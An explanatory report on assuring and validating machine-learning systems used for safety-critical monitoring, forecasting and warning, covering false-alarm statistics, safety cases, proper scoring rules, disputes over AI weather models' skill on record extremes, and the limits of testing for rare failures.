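# Assurance and validation of AI systems in safety-critical monitoring and warning roles

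## What do AI monitoring and warning systems do, and what is assurance?

A monitoring system continuously tracks measurements of something, such as a patient's circulation, a turbine's bearings or the ground under a city, and reports its state. A warning system is the whole chain from the sensors, through detection or forecasting, to the message and the people or machines that act on it. Many parts of these systems are ordinary software whose rules an engineer wrote, but machine learning has begun to take over some of the detection and forecasting. A machine-learned program gets its behaviour from training on examples, often millions of them, rather than from rules that someone wrote.

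A system is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies expert committee's study of the field as it stood at the end of 2024. Before anyone relies on such a system, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough, and on what evidence. Engineers call this work assurance.

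### Four roles

The Carnegie Mellon University textbook chapter *Safety* points out that software cannot be unsafe by itself. Harm occurs when software directly moves something in the world, or when a person acts on a result it shows. It therefore helps to sort these systems by what happens as a result of their output.

A forecasting system estimates a future state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a machine-learned model called AIFS as a fully operational system since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the model is trained to predict each recorded state of the atmosphere from the one before, and that it forecasts by repeating this step on its own predictions. It needs a starting state, which comes mostly from ECMWF's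 older physics-based system. ECMWF still runs both systems and upgraded them on the same day in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

Detection systems identify events that are happening or have just happened. In Taiwan, researchers built three deep-learning systems that detect tiny earthquakes in real time, and *A Deep-Learning-Based Real-Time Microearthquake Monitoring System (RT-MEMS) for Taiwan* reports more earthquakes in a month than the standard catalogue held. A longer catalogue is not necessarily better, but adding an entry does not require anyone to take urgent action.

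An alerting system prompts a person to look or act. At the National Earthquake Information Center of the US Geological Survey (USGS), software detects seismic waves in the noise, a seismologist checks the result, and a notice then goes out by mobile phone and email. USGS's *Improving Earthquake Monitoring with Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the live software was conventional and the deep-learning models ran only in a test copy.

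Some systems trigger an action themselves, without waiting for a person to respond. Fire suppression and reactor emergency shutdown systems work this way, mostly without machine learning. Automatic emergency braking in cars does too, and some versions use machine learning to recognise what is ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note a US rule that will make such braking standard on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. They also cite tests in which current versions helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

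The same detector can serve different roles without any change to its code. A false entry in an earthquake catalogue wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. If the same output goes straight to a train's brakes, the error stops the train, so evidence that was ample for the catalogue is far from enough for this use.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever the role, scoring usually begins with a two-by-two table. The Japan Meteorological Agency uses this one for forecasts of events that either happen or do not:

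| | Event happened | No event happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in time | Hit (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| No alert in time | Miss (*c*) | Correct rejection (*d*) |

A miss is a dangerous event for which no alert came in time. A false alarm is an alert for an event that did not happen. Whether an alert counts as a hit depends on its lead time, the interval between the alert or forecast and the event. A flood alert ten minutes ahead may be a hit for a driver approaching a ford but a miss for a hospital that needs six hours to move its patients. Whoever draws up the table of hits, misses and false alarms therefore has to set the required lead time first. Some messages come too late to warn anyone but still usefully inform people. USGS recounts that when a magnitude 3.5 earthquake shook Inglewood, California, in January 2021, a few phones received alerts a couple of minutes after the shaking.

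The table also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs at all in the setting where the system operates. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hours, and a detector catches 99% of events and alarms falsely in only 0.1% of quiet hours. Over a million hours there will be about 100 events. The detector catches 99 of them and misses one. There will also be 999,900 quiet hours, and 0.1% of those gives about 1,000 false alarms. Of roughly 1,099 alarms, 99 are real, which is 9%, or about one in eleven. In general, with base rate *p*, hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F*,

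$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

For the person on shift this means a real event about every fourteen months and a false alarm about every six weeks.

The false alarm *rate* and the false alarm *ratio* are often confused. The rate is the share of quiet hours with an alarm, *b*/(*b*+*d*), which is 0.1% in the example. The ratio is the share of alarms that are false, *b*/(*a*+*b*), which is 91%. 4IWVM (2009), a workshop tutorial on checking forecasts, gives separate formulas for the two. A vendor who advertises 0.1% and an operator who complains of 91% may both be right about the same detector. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because this detector is correct in 99.90% of hours, while a disconnected one that never sounds is correct in 99.99%.

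The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common events are where the detector is used. If events were ten times as common, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real. To reach one half at the original base rate, its designers would have to cut the false alarm rate tenfold.

Whether one in eleven is bad depends on how serious a miss is. Guidance hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says forecasters may deliberately overforecast a rare event, such as fog at an airport, if the consequences of missing it are serious enough. Any forecaster can reduce misses this way. In a worked example in CAWCR's *Common Verification Methods*, forecasting ten degrees too low would have caught all but one of the missed extreme cold temperatures, but false alarms would have risen dramatically. A hit rate is therefore close to worthless unless the false alarms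 are reported with it.

### What assurance means

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical software for decades, welcome the many efforts to make AI more reliable but don't call them assurance, because assurance requires someone to justify a claim that failures will stay below some bound.

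"Safe enough" is a social judgement as well as a technical one. The National Academies define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that context. Safety standards turn such judgements into graded levels of rigour. The "stated use" matters just as much. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but does not certify software separately, because the hazards lie in the surroundings where the software works.

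Validation is checking that a system does what its real use requires. Verification, in engineering, is checking a system against its specification. The National Academies describe validation as checking whether engineers built the right system, and verification as checking whether they built it correctly. Suppose a flood model's specification requires it to predict the level at a river gauge to within ten centimetres, and it does. The model passes verification, but it fails validation if the town needed to know which streets would flood.

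Meteorologists use "verification" to mean comparing forecasts with what happened, and the World Meteorological Organization has a group for it, the *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*. Engineers would consider this closer to validation, because it compares output with the world rather than with a document. A weather model can do well in forecast verification for years without ever being verified in the engineering sense.

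A safety case brings the evidence together. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. A top claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on tests, measurements or analysis that a critic can examine. The autopilot example that Bloomfield and Rushby use shows what goes into one:

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways they fail.
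2. They state what the autopilot must do, for instance hold altitude within some range.
3. They look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates and a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. They check that those requirements deal with every hazard they have found.
6. They specify how the system will work.
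7. They verify the specification and the finished system against the safety requirements.
8. They assemble the safety case, on which an authority decides whether the system may operate.

According to the same authors, no failure at step 7 has caused an accident in a modern aircraft. The failures occurred at step 5, and some of them began in earlier steps. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The weak point of this mature discipline is therefore specifying what a system must do, and machine learning makes that harder.

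An engineer can look up what an ordinary component should do with a given input. The National Academies explain that a learned component's specification is instead its set of training examples, and no such set covers every input. Safety therefore depends on the model behaving sensibly between the examples, which it may not do. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, and test photographs with the same pattern would not have revealed the mistake. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by altering backgrounds, but they cannot read the model's internal numbers as they would read code, so verification relies on testing.

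Testing alone is not enough when failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of running. Aviation can support such a rate because engineers also understand the design. The National Academies compare the same one-in-a-billion error rate with the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier. The comparison is loose, since one figure is a share of photographs and the other is the failure rate of a whole system, but no plausible choice of units would close the gap.

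There are two broad responses. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by established methods. For example, a conventional navigation system could override a learned pilot when a drone leaves its permitted airspace. This works less well where the guard has to perceive the world, which is often the learned component's job. The National Academies put more effort into the learned component. They want developers to specify how much data it needs and how those data must vary, make its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and add a detector for inputs unlike anything in training. Most warning systems will probably need elements of both approaches.

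New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that the difficulty of fitting machine learning into safety-critical applications has sharply limited its productive effect and will continue to do so. AIFS seems to be a counterexample, although it was a much easier place to start than a braking system, because it is a forecasting system and runs alongside a physics-based one.

### From historical test to operational duty

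Some assumptions behind a learned component cannot be checked before deployment, most importantly the assumption that its training data vary in every way that future data will. Evidence must therefore be gathered throughout the move towards operational use. The system is usually tested on historical data first, then run in shadow mode, then put into limited use, and finally into full operational use.

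The earthquake centre's work illustrates the first half of assurance, testing on historical data. William Yeck and his USGS colleagues trained three models on about 1.3 million seismic wave arrivals from 136,716 earthquakes between 2013 and 2019, then tested them on catalogued earthquakes. USGS reports that the models timed wave arrivals with a mean error of 0.57 seconds, identified the type of signal correctly in 92.8% of cases, and estimated the distance to the earthquake with 82.4% accuracy. A historical test like this is easy to run and repeat, but it uses archived data from events that analysts have already reviewed.

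Next, the team fed the models' output into a copy of the centre's processing system and ran the copy in parallel with the live one. The copy produced fewer false events from wind and traffic than the live system, found slightly more earthquakes and located them more accurately. Engineers use the term "parallel running" when old and new systems work on the same live data, whether or not users see both outputs. In shadow mode, which hospitals call a silent trial, the people who make decisions do not see the new system's output, so its errors cannot hurt anyone.

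Live trials also show whether a system that works well in one place works well in another. Baker, Armstrong and Pankow (2025), in *Using Machine Learning for Near Real-time Monitoring in Utah and Yellowstone*, compared a machine-learning system with their existing one. In their preliminary results, the new system showed no clear benefit in Utah but was far better in Yellowstone, which has swarms of small earthquakes.

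In limited use, people act on the output, but only in one region or hospital ward, or for one class of event, and the old system stays available. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formal version called bootstrapping. The owners start with only a few copies, so they need confidence in just the first year of operation. A year without failures then supports running a larger fleet the next year. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to relying on tests and accumulated experience alone, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the method is sound only if there was good reason for confidence at the outset. For a learned component, that reason can seldom come from understanding how it works internally, so it has to come from the guards and the fallback, which takes over when the system fails or its operators withdraw it.

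A system is on operational duty when people are officially entitled to rely on it and it has support and a fallback. Whatever its score, a system gains this status only when an organisation accepts responsibility for its output.

Rare events complicate every stage of this path. Very large earthquakes are scarce in the training data, so the USGS models work best on common small ones, and the older detection methods may remain better for the large ones. Waiting for more events does not help much either, because if they occur on average once per 10,000 hours, a year of shadow mode has about a 42% chance of containing none.

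The other complication is feedback loops, which begin once people act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert and prevents the patient from deteriorating, the record shows an alert with no event after it, which looks the same as a false alarm in the two-by-two table.

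## How is forecast accuracy judged when extreme events matter most?

The two-by-two table of hits, misses and false alarms suits a system that either sounds an alarm or does not. Most forecasts contain more information, such as a temperature or wind speed from a weather model, or a probability from a set of model runs. Meteorologists score these forecasts by how far they were from what happened, then average the scores over many places and days.

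Average accuracy summarises a model's performance on everyday weather well, but it can mislead anyone who issues warnings because dangerous weather contributes so little to the average. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). A model's global average could therefore improve while its cyclone forecasts get worse.

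### Scores and honest forecasts

The commonest average is the mean squared error. If $x_i$ is the forecast in case $i$ and $y_i$ is what happened, then over $n$ cases

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Squared error counts one error of ten degrees as much as a hundred errors of one degree, but it can still favour forecasts that miss extremes, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is always the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a health service acts at 40°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 41°C and will otherwise reach 33°C. The mean is 34.6°C, which will not occur and would not prompt the service to act. Its expected squared error is about 10, compared with about 51 for a forecast of 41°C, which would prompt action.

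Developers trained many of the first AI weather models to minimise squared error or a closely related measure. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), an account of a World Meteorological Organization project that compares weather models, explains that such training encourages a model to smooth away small features it cannot place reliably. Suppose a storm brings winds of 30 m/s to one county, but a model forecasts them for the county next door, and the wind everywhere else is 10 m/s. The forecast is off by 20 m/s in both counties, so its squared errors add up to 800. A forecast with no storm, just 10 m/s everywhere, is off by 20 m/s in only one county, so its total is 400.

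Forecasters who give probabilities don't have to choose between 34.6°C and 41°C. They usually get the probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs that differ slightly in their starting states or in the model itself. If 10 of 50 runs exceed 40°C, the forecast probability of exceeding 40°C is 20%.

The Brier score measures how good such a probability was. With *p* as the forecast probability, and *y* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score for one forecast is $(p-y)^2$, and lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

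$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. A score is proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the Brier score as strictly proper, and *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) states that such scores are meant to encourage honesty and prevent hedging.

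Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One example is the plain distance between *p* and *y*, where lower is better. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecaster who honestly said 30% would expect a score of 0.42, while one who always said 0% would expect 0.30. The score would therefore reward forecasters for saying that unlikely events had no chance of happening.

When events are rare, the Brier score, like plain accuracy, gives good marks to a forecast that never predicts the event. Researchers therefore often report a skill score, which is the share of a reference forecast's error that the new forecast removes. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) states that skill scores are in general improper, even when they are based on a proper score. However, they rank competing systems in the same order as the raw average scores do if all the systems are tested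 on the same cases and compared with the same reference forecast.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than *z*, and let *X* and *X′* be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz = E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

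The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can be written in two forms. The first adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. The second is the average distance between forecast and outcome, minus a term that grows with the forecast's spread. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives both forms and notes that the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is the absolute error. Suppose an ensemble gives equal chances to 33°C and 41°C. Whichever occurs, its CRPS is 4 − 2 = 2, while a single forecast of 37°C scores 4. To concentrate on extremes, researchers can add up only the Brier scores for thresholds above some dangerous level, which gives the threshold-weighted CRPS.

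### When a probability justifies action

A score compares forecasts, but a person who receives a probability still has to decide what to do with it. Let *C* be the cost of a protective action and *L* the loss it would avoid if the event happened. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

A town that can put up flood barriers for €20,000 and so avoid €400,000 of damage in a flood should do so whenever the probability of flooding exceeds 5%. If it put them up on 100 occasions with a 10% forecast, it would spend €2 million and prevent about €4 million of damage, even though the barriers would be unneeded about 90 times. A factory that would lose €120,000 by closing for the day, and save €400,000 if a flood came, should close only when the probability exceeds 30%, so it should stay open on a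 10% forecast.

Only avoidable loss counts. If the town's barriers would prevent just half of that €400,000, its threshold rises to 10%.

Under the cost-loss rule, a town can be right to act on its alarms even when most of them are false, as may happen with a threshold of 5%. The detector described earlier, with about one real alarm in eleven, is worth acting on whenever the response costs less than about 9% of the loss it avoids. The rule assumes that people respond to the tenth false alarm as they did to the first. It also assumes that costs and losses can be measured in the same unit, which is hard when lives are at stake.

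Forecast probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of events given a 30% chance should happen. If events given a 4% chance actually happen 6% of the time, a user who acts only when the forecast is at least 5% will do nothing on days when acting would be worthwhile.

The Brier score has a practical meaning under this rule. Imagine users whose ratios *c* = *C*/*L* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each with an avoidable loss of 1. Each acts if *p* exceeds *c*. Their average expense, minus what they would have paid with perfect foresight, is

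$$\int_0^p c\,dc+\int_p^1 y\,dc-\int_0^1 cy\,dc=\tfrac12(p-y)^2$$

or half the Brier score. Few warning services have users spread so evenly. If most of a service's users should act below 10%, a model can earn a better Brier score by separating 40% chances from 60% chances and be no more use to them. The service should also work out the expense at its users' own ratios.

### The forecaster's dilemma

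Scoring forecasts only on the occasions when an extreme event occurred makes always predicting a disaster a worthwhile strategy, because false alarms are not counted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) names this problem. People judge forecasts this way when they ask after a disaster whether that day's forecast was right, and researchers who care about extremes may do the same across many events.

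The method is also unfair to honest forecasters. In the heat example, someone who forecasts the mean of 34.6°C has errors that average zero over many such days, but on the days that reached 41°C, the same forecasts look 6.4 degrees too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this bias in a shop that questions its sales forecast only when the strawberries sell out by midday.

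*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically. When researchers score all cases, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean outcome, $E[Y]$. When they score only the cases above a threshold *t*, that forecast becomes $E[Y\mid Y>t]$, the mean outcome given that an extreme occurs. In the heat example, this means forecasting 41°C every day. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the threshold in advance, scoring every case, and giving more weight to what happens above the threshold.

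### The dispute over record-breaking weather

The choice of score is central to a current dispute over whether AI or physics-based models better forecast record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time.

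The researchers took the highest and lowest values for each grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Developers had trained almost all the AI models on the same years. Any later value outside that range counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave could produce many heat records in neighbouring cells.

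Across all 2020 weather, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except in Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking events alone, HRES did better at almost every lead time. The pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models underpredicted temperatures during record heat, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the hottest weather in their training data.

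Scoring only the cases where a record occurred is open to the forecaster's dilemma, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores false alarms. They therefore also compared how many of each model's forecast records came true when the models caught the same share of actual records. HRES again did better. The result was similar when they scored only the cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, though this set was much smaller. The finding therefore does not rest only on a score that ignores false alarms.

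An October 2026 paper by Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, shows how much the ranking nevertheless depends on the score. They compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, using 708 forecast start times in 2022 and lead times from one to ten days. They checked all the forecasts against the same reference data. When they scored only the records that actually occurred, HRES generally performed best. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

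The models make different kinds of mistake. Converting the study's percentages for heat records into counts gives the following picture for every 1,000 records that occurred:

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

For wind the AI models missed between 90% and 96% of records, and HRES missed 62%.

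Under the cost-loss rule, the choice of model depends on the user's ratio of *C* to *L*. Responding to every HRES alarm means 1,521 responses and leaves 469 events unprotected, while responding to every Aurora alarm means 380 responses and leaves 732 events unprotected. HRES is cheaper when $1521C+469L<380C+732L$, which holds if *C*/*L* is below about 23%. The town with the flood barriers would therefore want a model with HRES's pattern of errors, and the factory would want one with Aurora's.

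The threshold-weighted squared error does not measure this kind of cost. Suppose the record is 40°C. A forecast of 38°C receives a penalty of 4 if the temperature reaches 42°C, while a forecast of 42°C receives a penalty of 12 if the temperature reaches only 38°C. The false alarm is penalized three times as much as the equally large miss, but most warning services would want the miss to carry the larger penalty. Biegert and colleagues say that the factor of three is a mathematical property of the score, not an economic ratio.

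They also split each model's score into two parts: how well its forecasts distinguish likely records from unlikely ones, and how far its stated values are off. The models were similar on the first part, with Pangu-Weather the weakest, and differed mostly on the second. This suggests that much of the gap can be corrected. A service could, for example, warn whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree of the record. But the researchers fitted their corrections to the same 2022 data on which they scored the models, so the result is a best case. It also seems at odds with the earlier finding that HRES was better even at an equal share of records caught. The two studies used different years and partly different models and reference data, so the disagreement is unresolved.

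A third group, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), rejects this comparison. They argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that HRES shows one possible course of the weather, while an AI model trained on squared error estimates the average of all possible courses. Averaging dampens extremes, so they compared ensembles instead. They tested two Google models, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

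Three days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% (FGN) and 21% (GenCast). Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 ECMWF members even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

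Weather services rarely use a raw ensemble, so Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to ECMWF's. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, meaning that they exceeded every member, which was as good as the AI models. But it forecast records too often. They occurred at only 0.72 times the predicted frequency, and the ensemble's Brier score improved by just 14%. The share of records missed doesn't measure false alarms, so on that measure alone the corrected ensemble would have looked equal to the AI models.

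The choice of reference data had almost as large an effect. Wessel and colleagues first checked the forecasts against the starting states of HRES, which combine recent observations with a short physics-based forecast. These contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models had worse Brier scores than the ECMWF ensemble for records three days ahead, although they still had better scores twelve hours later, when it was daytime over most land. Developers had fine-tuned both AI models on the HRES starting states, and the models had learned that dataset's peculiarities.

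Weather station readings provide a more independent check, although both datasets also use them. At 5,778 stations, the AI ensembles again did better on record heat, with Brier scores 7–10% better at three days and 16–19% better at three and a half days. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. People experience the temperature at a particular place rather than the average over a grid cell, so these less favourable figures are closer to what a warning service needs.

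The study by Wessel and colleagues seriously weakens the claim that AI models cannot forecast record heat. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same past weather, but these models did no worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. However, the test covered only one year and one variable, and temperature is a relatively easy test because it varies smoothly. The ECMWF ensemble's resolution has also increased since then. Wind records, where the deterministic AI models did worst, remain untested in this way. In a May 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the Zhang study, said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Physics World reports that his team is now testing probabilistic AI models too.

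### Tropical cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues, who include researchers at the insurer AXA, provide some evidence on wind in an October 2026 study of 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For storms in 2025, they used each ensemble's predicted positions to map where the storm was likely to be, then scored the probability density at its actual location. FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast did so on 78%.

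The AI models were less successful at predicting storm strength. FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data on average. An emergency manager using an AI ensemble might therefore know more accurately which stretch of coast to evacuate but underestimate how strong the winds will be. Location and wind strength need separate scores, because a combined score can improve while forecasts of peak wind get worse. In an earlier set of storms, from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than another AI model, FourCastNet 3, but a larger error in peak wind.

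The researchers chose only storms that had become hurricanes, so they could not count forecasts of cyclones that never formed. They also scored positions only in ensemble members that contained the storm. The advantage is not universal, as they mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. Researchers test separately whether AI models can forecast storms stronger than any they have seen, by withholding strong storms from training.

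### What to settle before the test

A warning service can avoid much of this confusion by writing down what it needs before it sees any results, for example when a city is choosing a model for its heat warnings.

Evaluators first have to define the event, including the place and the lead time. "A heatwave" is too vague, so the definition might be "a daily maximum temperature above a specified threshold at the city's weather station, forecast at least 48 hours ahead."

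The threshold for an extreme event should be based on harm. If deaths begin to rise at 38°C, 38°C is the natural choice, whether or not it is a record. Zhang, Wessel and their colleagues defined records separately for each month, so an unusually mild January night can count as record heat. That is a sensible way to test whether a model can forecast values outside the range of its training data, but a city can learn little from it about how well the model forecasts dangerously hot afternoons.

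The city should use the station's own readings as reference data, because they are close to what people will experience and no model produced them. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that checking a forecast against an analysis of the weather from the same centre favours that centre's model. The project they describe therefore provides analyses from five centres. A service without good local measurements could repeat its test with two or more references and see whether the same model performs best each time.

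The score should be proper and cover every day, including uneventful ones. The Brier score for exceeding 38°C would be enough, with the threshold-weighted CRPS added if the response depends on how hot it gets. The city should also check calibration near the probability at which it would act. It will need to report uncertainty, since average scores from small samples are unreliable. Ten summers might contain 30 days above 38°C, but if those days fall in six heatwaves, the city has closer to six independent tests than 30.

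Finally, the city has to state the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm. Its health department and emergency services should set this figure, because a model developer can't know it. If opening cooling centres costs 5% of the loss it would avoid, the city should count the misses and false alarms that result from acting at 5%. If officials can only narrow the figure to between 5% and 30%, they should calculate the expense across that range. In the 2022 heat comparison, the model with the lowest expense changes from HRES to Aurora at about 23%, so officials who expected a figure near 23% would need a more precise estimate before choosing a model.

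## How can a system be tested against events that have hardly ever happened?

The city in the last example had only about six separate heatwaves in ten summers on which to test a forecasting model. There are even fewer test cases for rarer dangers. A fault may produce one great earthquake in several lifetimes, and the warning system has to work for the first one it faces.

Evaluators can work out in advance how many events they would need to support a claim about such a system. They usually need far more than have occurred, so they replay recorded events, simulate new ones, or hide the strongest events from a model during training and test it on them afterwards.

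### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a detector misses a fraction *p* of dangerous events, and each event is an independent trial. The chance that it catches all of the next *n* events is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record lets evaluators rule out *p* with 95% confidence. The highest miss rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

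because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is rough for small *n*. After ten events without a miss, the exact bound is 26%, so a detector with a perfect record of ten out of ten might still miss a quarter of all events.

Showing that a detector's miss rate is below 10% takes 29 events without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. If the detector misses one event, the 1% target requires 473 events in total. A hospital that watches for a common complication might collect 299 cases in a year. If the events occur once per 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, collecting 299 would take about 340 years.

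The same rule applies to false alarms, with hours in place of events. A false trip is an automatic action, such as stopping a train, taken when there is no event. To show that false trips occur less than once in 100,000 hours, operators need about 300,000 hours without one, which is 34 years. They could run 34 copies for a year instead, but that is equally good evidence only if the copies fail independently. If one faulty update would disable all 34 on the same night, the year of testing is much weaker evidence about that danger than 34 years would be.

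### Why testing runs out

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion failure rates mentioned earlier, even if many copies run at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

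Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took failure rates that an earlier experiment had recorded for six programs as their faults were removed, and extrapolated the trends to the required rate. They estimated that finding the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones hardly ever cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

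Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, but if a program handles only one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could in theory demonstrate the same reliability in 1.32 years.

Many forecasting systems are slow in this sense, so the exception could apply to them. But those 1.32 years of computing would require about 417 million daily test cases, or more than a million years of weather, and testers would need to know the right answer in every case. A warning service is therefore more likely to run out of events to test on than computing time.

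### Ways around the limit

One reply is that nobody judges a system by its test record alone. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for combining a test with what the assessor believed before it. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

$$R(t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

where *a* and *b* describe the earlier belief. With *a* = 1, *b* works like a number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the system before the test begins. The system then has an even chance of surviving another $b+t_0$ hours. Suppose the assessor wants that figure to be a million hours and can test for a thousand. The other 999,000 have to come from *b*, so the assessor must have believed nearly the whole claim before the test started.

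That belief needs its own evidence. A developer might point to a method that has always produced reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes this is 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the new system falls short. A developer might also argue that a new system is a small improvement on a trusted one, but this argument works only when engineers understand how each change affects the whole system. It is weak for a neural network, because retraining can alter all of its parameters at once.

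Another approach is to add a second channel, meaning a separate system that does the same job. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Two weather models trained on the same forty years of data could well share a weakness in the same unprecedented storm.

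Testing cannot settle whether two very reliable channels are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the channels were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse channels improve reliability, but they consider the improvement very difficult to quantify.

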